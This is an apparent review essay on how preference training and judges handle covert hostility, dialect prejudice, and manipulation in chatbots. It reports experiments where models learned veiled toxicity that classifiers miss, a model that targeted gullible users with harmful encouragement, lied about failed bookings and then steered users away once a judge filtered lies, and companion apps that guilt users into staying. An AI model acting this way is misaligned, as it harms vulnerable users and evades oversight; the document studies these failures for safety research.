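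Annotators also disagree about open hostility. In the newspaper comments that Gilda and colleagues used, agreement on a scale similar to kappa was 0.36 for both condescension and open hostility. Comer and colleagues had three people review tweets that Perspective had rated as highly toxic, and the reviewers' kappa was only 0.22. Unreliable labels are therefore no more a reason to give up on measuring condescension than on measuring rudeness.

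Covert hostility is defined by what a text conveys, so researchers can establish ground truth without settling the part of the dispute about speakers' motives. The labels still depend on readers, so researchers have to decide whose readings count and keep each reader's verdict. A majority vote would record the "naturally athletic" post as harmless if most voters missed the stereotype. Researchers also need to compare a judge's score with the level of agreement among people, because a judge that differs from the official label may only match a minority of readers.

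A test for condescension should include borderline cases, because a model trained against a politeness judge might produce mostly those. When Pérez-Almendros and colleagues dropped them, agreement between annotators rose from 0.41 to 0.61. A better way to deal with disagreement is to have the same people read replies from before and after training, without knowing which are which. A reader who is quick to see condescension will inflate both counts, but a change between them can still be informative.

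## Dialect prejudice that remained after preference training

A reader can usually point to the words that make a remark condescending, but a prejudiced decision may contain no offensive words. If a language model recommends one person for work as a cook and another for work as a professor, both answers can be polite. The prejudice shows only when someone compares the answers and finds that the two people did not differ in any way that should matter.

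Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024) made this comparison for African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar. They call what they found covert racism, which differs from covert hostility as defined earlier because even a well-informed reader couldn't recognise it in a single answer.

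### The matched-guise method

In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues published a study in which people heard the same message in two languages and rated the speakers. Any difference in the ratings therefore had to come from attitudes to the language. Researchers call this a matched-guise test.

Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model considered various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. The score for an adjective x is

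q(x) = average over all pairs of log [P(x after the AAE text) / P(x after the standard text)].

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. A score of 0.1, for instance, means the adjective is about 10% more probable after the AAE version.

The researchers repeated the test with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, because real applicants differ in what they say as well as how they say it. The two versions gave similar results, and the main figures combine them, so those figures include some effect of topic as well as dialect.

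The study covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through human-feedback training, a form of preference training.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

The adjectives came from studies in 1933, 1951 and 1969, in which researchers asked American students which traits they associated with different ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most with African American English (AAE) included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which the students of 1933 and 1951 had also placed in their top five for Black Americans. The models' associations with AAE were more negative than those in any of the human studies. But when the prompts explicitly mentioned Black people, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant".

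The models were slightly less likely to associate AAE speakers with any job at all. The jobs they associated least with AAE, such as psychologist, professor and economist, require a degree. The jobs they associated most with AAE included cook, soldier, guard and several in music and entertainment.

In the criminal cases, a tweet was the only evidence. When asked to convict or acquit a person accused of an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English (AAE) and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When sentencing a person who had committed murder, they chose death over life in 27.7% of the AAE cases and 22.8% of the standard English cases. Because the tweets had nothing to do with any crime, the difference between the dialects matters more than the overall rates, but it doesn't show how a model would decide a case with real evidence.

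Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and text with random errors. They concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the results. Single features of AAE, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to evoke the stereotypes.

### What changed with human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human-feedback training by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. The table shows two measures. Favourability is the average rating, from −2 to 2, of the five most strongly associated adjectives. Stereotype strength is how much more the model associates the group with the stereotypes of 1933 than with other adjectives.

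| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability, race named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Views of Black people improved significantly on both measures when the prompt named race. Neither change in the dialect rows was statistically significant.

Hofmann and colleagues write in their abstract that preference training can "exacerbate the discrepancy between covert and overt stereotypes". That is accurate, since the gap in favourability grew from 1.37 to 2.08, but it grew only because the stated views improved. In their discussion they go further and describe models trained with human feedback as showing stronger covert prejudice. Their comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 doesn't support this. (They did find more covert prejudice in larger models.)

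The comparison can't rule out a change either. It used nine prompts, so it could easily have missed a small change. OpenAI built GPT-3.5 on a newer base model whose training included more computer code, so human feedback wasn't the only difference between the two models.

Preference training might leave dialect prejudice unchanged because a rater who reads the suggestion "cook" doesn't know what the model would have suggested to someone who wrote in standard English. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. A politeness judge has the same limitation as the rater, because it would give the polite suggestions "cook" and "professor" similar scores. Training on those scores would then neither reward nor penalize the prejudice.

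### Later models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar contrast without using dialect. They tested eight models that had been through preference training, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. When a question on a standard bias test gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. But when they asked it to write "black" or "white" next to each of 16 words, it put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones.

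Bai and colleagues also asked the models to decide between two people. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then chose one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. It tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. Across the eight models, both the word test and the decision test showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the decisions were less biased than the associations. The models refused about a fifth of the decision prompts and none of the word prompts, which suggests that their safety training hadn't taught them to treat the word prompts as sensitive.

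The result for the words "black" and "white" is hard to interpret because they also name colours, and English has long associated dark colours with gloom. The bias was smaller when the test used African names.

Later tests have found dialect prejudice in many newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to label the AAE version professional, by 77 percentage points on average, and less likely to label its writer hireable, by 31 points. Eighteen labeled the AAE version toxic more often, by an average of 9 points.

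The question about professional tone is partly about convention, and a model could answer it by predicting how employers would react. The toxicity result is better evidence of prejudice, since the two versions had the same content. It also matters for training, because a politeness judge with this bias would penalise the dialect itself. But the test used only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg made by applying a list of AAE features.

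The same models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected when they trained against discrimination by name, which is easy to check. That would fit the pattern in GPT-3.5, but he tested only finished models, so he couldn't see what training had changed.

Some results are weaker or point the other way. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, most of the differences were small to moderate. The differences grew when the models saw both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. In side-by-side comparisons, telling the models which dialect they were reading made two of the three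 more biased, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found more favourable views when the prompt named race. These findings don't strictly conflict, because naming a dialect isn't the same as naming a race, but they show that a model that behaves well on one explicit question may not behave well on another.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) asked ten open models about tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after AAE than after standard English. However, when they replaced the dialect texts with trivial facts, such as whether a person liked red or blue, the scores moved almost as much. Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable, which isn't a coherent stereotype. AAE and Pidgin were also much harder for the models to predict than standard English, so the method may partly measure unfamiliarity.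 Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the AAE result, because positive adjectives became less probable while negative ones became more probable.

Dialect prejudice also affects groups other than Black speakers. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports mostly moderate to large effects, although the models associated dialect speakers with friendliness. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces implicit bias in some cases.

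Most of these studies measure associations and decisions, but two others looked at what models write. Abdullah and Orji describe a 2024 study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues, in which native speakers of less prestigious kinds of English found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's replies to those kinds of English more condescending than their replies to standard English. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), models wrote text in African American English that contained stereotypes about Black people's upbringing but had a more positive tone than text by real speakers. A judge that scored only tone would have rated that text favorably. Neither result shows that training produced the condescension or the stereotypes.

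### Left behind, created or hidden

A developer can run the dialect test on a model before and after preference training. An unchanged score means training left the prejudice in place, while a higher score means training created or enlarged it. For prejudice, these outcomes correspond roughly to concentration and escape. A test of the finished model alone can't distinguish them, so the studies by Bai and colleagues and by Törnberg don't settle the question.

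It is harder to establish that training taught the model to hide a prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback obscures racism on the surface, which suggests that the model has a single prejudice and has stopped expressing it openly. But they also argue that dialect prejudice is a fundamentally different kind of bias from prejudice against a named race. If that is right, training reduced prejudice against a named race and left dialect prejudice unchanged without hiding either, though developers who tested only for the first would have missed the second.

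Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran the dialect test on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, before and after training it on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Two of their three methods trained the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The third used a reward model to score Llama's answers, much as a judge would.

None of the methods changed the pattern of dialect associations much. Llama associated AAE with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits before and after training. One method made nearly every trait, flattering or not, more probable with AAE by a similar amount. Stated views about named races changed more. A second small model, Mistral 7B, also kept its own pattern.

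This is the best evidence that ordinary preference training leaves dialect prejudice behind, and it avoids the main problem with comparing GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because each model served as its own baseline. But the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and they acknowledge that full training might have had more effect. Meta's own version of Llama 3, which had much more training, showed less difference between good and bad traits and associated almost every trait more with standard English. Barnhart and colleagues call this a new bias, but a model that associates both good and bad traits less with AAE speakers isn't obviously more contemptuous of them.

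Another before-and-after comparison suggests that training increased prejudice. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), who included Hofmann and Bai, gave a version of the black-and-white word test to the base model of Llama 3 70B and to Meta's trained version. A neutral model would link "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons in 50% of associations. The base model did so in 64.1% and the trained model in 91.4%. Meanwhile, agreement with openly racist statements fell from 49.6% to 8.1%.

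The trained model's figure was only 38.5% when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colours, so it leaned slightly the other way. Sun and colleagues found that the trained model tended to process "black" and "white" as colours when the context was ambiguous. They think this kept its safeguards from activating. When they altered a smaller Llama model's internal activity to make race more prominent, its biased associations fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. That supports their explanation, but a model that treats "black" as a colour may partly be reproducing what English speakers associate with the colour. The jump to 91.4% is therefore weaker evidence of growing racial prejudice than it appears.

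Training can create unwanted behaviour. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases in LLMs?* (2026) measured how often models know the right answer but abandon it because of a misleading cue in the prompt. The rate was 5.3% in base models and 57.7% after they had learned to imitate example answers, the usual first step before preference training. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), agreement with stereotypes rose from under 40% to over 80% during training, and most of the rise came at the same step. The suggested reason is that the models learned to agree with users. Neither result involves dialect, but both show how large a change training can cause.

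A biased judge could be another cause. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often score standard English higher than AAE, and that they match human preferences less well on AAE texts, by about 4 percentage points. Training against such a judge would discourage a model from writing AAE. A test of reward models can't show whether that training would also make the model more biased against people who write AAE.

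A developer would have to train two copies of the same base model on the same prompts, with the politeness score in only one copy's reward, to measure the effect of a politeness judge. Running the dialect test on both copies before, during and after training would show whether the prejudice stayed, grew or shrank, and whether the judge was responsible. None of these studies made the full comparison. Barnhart and colleagues came closest, but their training data mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, and they had no second copy to isolate the effect of politeness.

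## An experiment that separated a toxicity penalty from a reward for hostility

In 2023, Wen and colleagues made a similar comparison for toxicity. They rewarded a language model for veiled toxicity to find out how much it could produce without classifiers detecting it. They also trained copies with parts of the reward removed, to see what each part contributed. One copy received only a penalty from a toxicity judge, as a chatbot might in ordinary safety training.

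### Two rewards, together and apart

Wen and colleagues first trained LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, to imitate veiled toxic replies by GPT-3.5, so it already produced them often when reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores for its outputs, and here the score had two parts. The hostility reward came from a reward model that ranked veiled toxicity above both open insults and harmless replies. The toxicity penalty grew with a classifier's confidence that a reply was toxic. This classifier had learned from BAD (Bot-Adversarial Dialogue), a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots into toxic replies.

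The researchers tested each version of the model on 311 messages from conversations of this kind. Three annotators, all university students of English, labeled each reply toxic or not toxic. Five classifiers then judged the replies the annotators had labeled toxic: Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service, the BAD classifier, a classifier trained on machine-written hate speech, and Davinci003, an OpenAI language model that followed written instructions.

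The table shows the results. Multiplying the share of toxic replies by the average miss rate estimates what share of all replies were toxic and got past a typical classifier.

| Reward | Toxic replies | Average miss rate | Toxic and missed | Toxic and caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.02% | 76.67% | 41% | 13% |
| Hostility reward only | 54.61% | 81.75% | 45% | 10% |
| Toxicity penalty only | 20.90% | 86.34% | 18% | 3% |
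| Both | 58.84% | 86.58% | 51% | 8% |

The penalty alone cut undetected toxicity from 41% of all replies to 18%. The miss rate rose anyway, because the toxicity the classifiers caught fell by a larger proportion, from 13% to 3%. This is an example of concentration, since there was much less toxicity but what remained was harder to detect. Someone who looked only at the miss rate would think the penalty and the full reward did about the same damage, since both ended near 86%.

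Undetected toxicity clearly increased only when training combined the toxicity penalty with a reward for hostility. It then reached 51% of replies, which counts as escape, although the researchers intended to cause it. With the hostility reward alone, it rose from 41% to 45%, a difference of about ten replies out of 311 that could easily be chance.

The effect of the penalty therefore depended on what else the reward favoured. By itself, the penalty reduced every measure of toxicity in the experiment except the miss rate. Added to the hostility reward, it seems to have raised undetected toxicity from 45% to 51%. One would expect this, because the combined reward is highest for contempt that the judge doesn't detect. But the increase is only about 20 replies, which is weak evidence on its own.

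### Why undetected toxicity fell

A rough check suggests that the penalty removed a lot of toxicity that the BAD classifier would have passed, as well as what it caught. The starting model gave 168 toxic replies, and the classifier caught 60 of them. If training had removed only those 60, 108 of the remaining 251 replies would have been toxic, or 43%. The actual figure after training was 20.9%.

One likely reason is that the penalty used the classifier's confidence instead of its yes-or-no decision. Suppose the classifier rates a veiled insult 20% likely to be toxic and a harmless reply 2% likely. It accepts both, but the insult still gets a larger penalty. A judge that only accepted or rejected replies would give both the same score. Training may also generalise, so that a model that learns not to insult people in one conversation becomes more civil in others. The experiment can't separate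 these explanations.

Wen and colleagues' simpler explanation is that existing classifiers barely recognise veiled toxicity, so a penalty based on one mostly steers the model towards harmless replies. Toxicity also fell substantially when they gave the penalty too much weight in the combined reward.

These results challenge a common argument about safety training. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) argues that such training turned explicit harm against women into subtler forms over successive GPT models, because a model rewarded for low toxicity scores gets no signal to reduce harm that avoids the telltale words. The missing signal would explain why subtle harm survives, but not why it would grow. The evidence comes from comparing generations of models that also differed in their training data, and the paper acknowledges that cleaner data could have reduced the explicit violence without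 any safety training.

### How far the result can be trusted

Undetected toxic replies fell sharply after training with the penalty alone, from about 129 to 56. The evidence that the miss rate rose is weaker. Only 65 replies were toxic after this training, and the classifiers missed about 56 of them on average. At the starting model's miss rate they would have missed about 50, so the evidence that the remaining toxic replies became harder to detect is a difference of about six replies.

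The average also includes the BAD classifier, which had supplied the penalty. Under the full reward, the BAD classifier's miss rate rose from 64% to 90%, while the average for the other four rose only from 80% to 86%. Wen and colleagues do not report these figures separately for the penalty alone. Some of the rise under the penalty alone may have occurred because the model learned the BAD classifier's weaknesses, rather than because its replies became subtler.

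Unlike an ordinary chatbot, this model gave toxic replies more than half the time before reinforcement learning began, because the researchers had trained it on veiled toxicity. The reward also included a standard penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which is meant to limit reward hacking. By keeping the model close to its toxic starting point, the drift penalty may have preserved toxicity that the classifier's penalty would otherwise have removed. The drift penalty would help keep a chatbot courteous if it started out that way.

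Ordinary training could be riskier than this experiment suggests in other ways. A politeness judge may score patronising replies above plain, respectful ones, and other parts of the reward, such as users' approval, may favour hostility.

The annotators' idea of toxicity was also broader than hostility. Of the toxic replies from the model trained with both terms, they judged that 39% offended the user, 30% were unfair or discriminatory, 23% endorsed something toxic the user had said, and 8% gave biased or misleading opinions on sensitive topics. Replies of the last two kinds can be harmful without conveying contempt. The experiment doesn't show which kinds remained when the model was trained with only the penalty.

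The hostility reward was also imperfect, because GPT-3.5 had labeled the replies used to train the reward model, and nearly 30% of those it called harmless were veiled toxicity. A more accurate reward might have raised undetected toxicity above 51%, and so might a larger model. The miss rate rose steadily with model size from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, the largest size the researchers had the resources to test.

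### Later experiments

No published experiment appears to have trained an ordinary chatbot against a politeness judge and then asked people to label the covert hostility that remained. A later experiment, reported in *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), repeats the comparison of rewards with human labels. It used Chinese text and an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write toxic replies. That model gave toxic replies to 725 of 1,361 prompts, or 53%. Training it only to pass a judge reduced the figure to 9.60%. Training it only with a reward for veiled hostility left the figure at 52.75%, and using both rewards raised it to 77.51%.

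The pattern matches the one from 2023 and is stronger. Classifiers had missed about 60% of the starting model's toxic replies, so roughly 32% of all its replies contained undetected toxicity. After training against the judge alone, that share would have fallen to under 10% even if the classifiers had missed every toxic reply. The reward for passing the judge almost eliminated toxicity when used alone, but it was associated with 25 percentage points more toxicity when the model was also rewarded for hostility.

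However, Kang, Lu and colleagues suggest that the model trained only to pass the judge may have learned to give abnormal, irrelevant or nearly meaningless replies instead of courteous ones. That would also be reward hacking, but not covert hostility.

The experiment also helps address the worry that classifiers from 2023 are out of date. Of the toxic replies produced under both rewards, GPT-5.4 missed 67% and Claude Opus 4.6 missed 65%. These judges saw only the reply, without the message it answered, so they might miss fewer if they could read the whole conversation.

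Other experiments have trained models against toxicity judges but measured the result with classifiers. Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024), in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge designed to detect more than rude words. It combined Perspective API with a classifier for implicit toxicity and another that used the preceding conversation as context. The toxicity of a small chatbot's replies to provocative messages from the forum 4chan fell from 24% to 5%, as measured by the same judge.

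After 10 to 20 rounds of training, though, the chatbot began to ignore what people had written and fall back on a stock question, "I'm not sure what you're talking about. What do you mean by ...?" Automatic scores for coherence and grammar rose slightly during training, so they didn't reveal the problem. The question is a reasonable reply to an insult but useless to someone making a sincere request. This result suggests that a chatbot can satisfy a toxicity judge more easily by being evasive than by disguising contempt.

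*IF-GUIDE* (2025) provides some evidence that implicit toxicity falls too. Preference training against toxicity lowered the probability of implicit toxicity in a small model's output from 0.563 to 0.406, and from 0.351 to 0.217 when the prompts were not toxic. But these probabilities came from a classifier trained on machine-written hate speech, and a similar classifier in the 2023 experiment missed 69% of the starting model's toxic replies.

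*Dr. Post-Training* (2026) uses one toxicity detector for the reward and a separate one for evaluation, though both may have the same blind spot.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), an older DeepMind study, did have people read the output. It reduced toxicity without reinforcement learning, by filtering the training data, filtering the output and steering the model during generation. Human ratings of toxicity fell along with Perspective API's scores. After the strongest measures, most of the texts that Perspective still rated as very toxic were false alarms. For one heavily filtered model, 30% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

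As a model improves, a judge's false alarms can make up more of what it flags, and its misses can make up more of the toxicity that remains. Welbl and colleagues could see the false alarms clearly because they gave annotators extra high-scoring texts. Veiled toxicity would mostly have been among the low-scoring texts, and the study did not set out to examine subtle harms.

### Retraining the classifier

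Training on labeled examples can help a judge catch veiled toxicity that it previously missed. The BAD classifier caught 75.15% of toxic replies in conversations like those in its training data, but only 9.84% of toxic replies from the model trained with both rewards. Wen and colleagues trained a new classifier of the same type on the BAD conversations and 4,000 labeled replies, half from GPT-3.5 and half from the trained model. The new classifier caught 78.69% of the trained model's toxic replies and did slightly better than the old one on the BAD conversations.

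The new classifier still caught 71.58% without examples from the trained model, so most of the improvement didn't depend on them. A developer could therefore repair much of this blind spot before training begins by using veiled toxicity from an existing model.

These figures measure only the share of toxic replies that the classifier caught, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. Wen and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. The Chinese experiment included a fairer test, in which a third of the texts were harmless. A classifier trained with the model-written examples was right 91.97% of the time, compared with 90.83% for one trained on a mixture of public datasets, so the new examples helped only a little.

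The test replies in 2023 also came from the same two models as the new training examples. A classifier can learn those models' habits without learning to recognise contempt in general. Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, note that earlier methods of training detectors improve results on familiar data but can overfit surface cues and transfer poorly to other datasets. Their method, which pairs posts with a statement of what they imply, often transfers better. *HatePrototypes* (2025) suggests that less labeling may be necessary. It represents each class by a summary of a detector's internal activity on as few as 50 examples, and reports that these summaries transfer between explicit and implicit hate.

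All of these methods need accurate labels. Lees, Kivlichan and colleagues (2021), at the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective API, found that crowdworkers labeled covert toxicity unreliably. Mistaken labels can cause classifiers to miss veiled hostility. In *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* (2020), about a fifth of the training examples labeled inoffensive were veiled offences, and an ordinary classifier trained on such data caught only 1.2% of veiled offences in a test. The proposed remedy is to trace the classifier's mistakes to the training examples that most influenced them, correct those labels and retrain the classifier.

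Wen and colleagues retrained their classifier but did not use it as a judge in a new round of reinforcement learning. The retrained classifier still missed about a fifth of the trained model's toxic replies. A penalty based on it might also reduce the replies it misses, as the first penalty did, but a reward that also favoured hostility would give the model an incentive to produce more of them.

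## Manipulation in a friendly tone

Few developers would reward a chatbot for contempt outside an experiment, but many reward it for pleasing its users, which can favour manipulation. A user may be more likely to press the thumbs-up button when told that her business plan is brilliant than when told that it will fail. If developers train on those ratings, they reward flattery without meaning to.

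A politeness judge does little to discourage friendly manipulation. It penalizes insults, but praise, reassurance and pleas to stay are already polite. A model that flatters its users can therefore get high ratings from both the judge and the users.

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear. It becomes manipulation when it exploits someone's vanity, fear or loneliness, or leaves them with a false belief.

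There is some evidence that people rate misleading chatbots highly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss a conspiracy theory with Americans who were unsure about it. The models argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and changed beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than did those who heard the case against it, and they also reported more trust in AI. Nobody trained a model on these ratings, but doing so would have rewarded the misleading conversations.

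*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts from a large Reddit community about ChatGPT. Many users found the praise at the start of its answers irritating, but people coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation. The users most likely to reward sycophancy may therefore include some of those it can harm most.

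### A chatbot trained to please simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from users who sometimes prefer harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, labelled the top-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and trained the model towards the first group and away from the second.

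The experiment had four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of the booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
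| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in the Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

The replies could be very warm. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever, compared the theft to a temporary loan and told her it was proud of her. Nothing in that reply is rude, so a judge that scored only tone would penalize it little, if at all.

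The researchers built the incentive into the simulation. In the therapy setting, they told the model playing the user what that user wanted, such as approval for overspending. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful step always had a good experience afterwards, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. So the experiment shows what training can do when users reward harmful answers, but not how often real users reward them. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which preference training led models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions.

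### Different treatment for susceptible users

Most people who seek help with an addiction probably don't want a chatbot to encourage it, so the researchers ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some users rewarded encouragement. The model saw notes about each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

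The model could target susceptible users without being told they were gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the only clue was that the susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups sent the same opening messages, so the model had to tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

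Standard tests mostly missed the change. Training often had no effect on the model's scores on two sycophancy tests or on a toxicity test scored by Perspective API. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences, so Perspective never scored its manipulative replies. The test failed at least as much because of its prompts as because of the classifier. To detect the manipulation, a developer would have to test the model with users like the ones it had learned to exploit.

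The model's reasoning would also have been a poor guide to its behaviour. When Williams and colleagues told a model trained in the therapy setting to examine its motives before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A monitor that looked for ill will would usually have found concern. (The instructions pressed the model very hard for reasons, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what produces its answer.)

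### When a judge filtered the training data

The obvious remedy is to have a judge remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learns from them. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of this with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the first, they asked the judge whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful. In the second, they gave it a list of principles, and in the third, they had it rate harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. The fourth used the same question as the first, but turned the rejected conversations into examples of what not to do.

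Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, although no version was clearly the best. According to the abstract, the safeguards sometimes led to "subtler manipulative behaviors". The evidence comes mainly from the booking setting, where the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers report this for all four versions of the filter.

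The judge could see the error that the user couldn't, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. It still passed many of the conversations in which the chatbot discouraged a booking, probably because a question about the weather looks like ordinary advice.

The error messages included an instruction not to suggest the booking after an error, which may have contributed to the result. The instruction can't explain the result alone, because the original model received it too and rarely misbehaved. But it may have made discouraging replies more common at the start of training, so there were more of them to reinforce, and it may have made them look more acceptable to the judge.

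In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, and those it passed were much less harmful than the model's usual output. The model could still learn to behave harmfully from these borderline cases, possibly because training favoured the highest-rated of them, which were probably closest to what the judge would have rejected. In the advice setting, the judge missed much of the subtle nudging, which left a good deal of manipulation in the training data but isn't evidence that the filter made the manipulation subtler.

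The booking result counts as escape because a kind of manipulation the judge regularly missed became more common during training. It is less clear whether the filter left users worse off. Someone who believes a false confirmation may arrive at the airport without a ticket, while someone the chatbot talked out of a trip at least knows they have no booking.

The incentive to manipulate came from the simulated users' ratings, not from the judge. An honest reply, such as "The booking failed, please try again later", would have passed the filter, but the users gave low ratings to replies that mentioned the error. Once the filter had removed the lies, discouraging the trip was another way to avoid mentioning the error. A politeness judge used alone would create no incentive to choose the discouraging reply over an honest and courteous one.

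Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar incentive affected ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described the new model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

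OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

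Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing problems with that signal.

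This is the best evidence from a real product that user ratings can increase sycophancy, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, and OpenAI gave no results for a version trained without the new reward.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some apps offer an artificial friend or partner and earn more when people spend longer talking to it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, and the researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 responses from each app.

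On average, 37.4% of responses from five of the apps were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by hints that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for mental wellbeing and produced no manipulative responses, so a companion chatbot doesn't have to behave this way.

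To see whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. When it replied, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. When it begged them not to leave, saying it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

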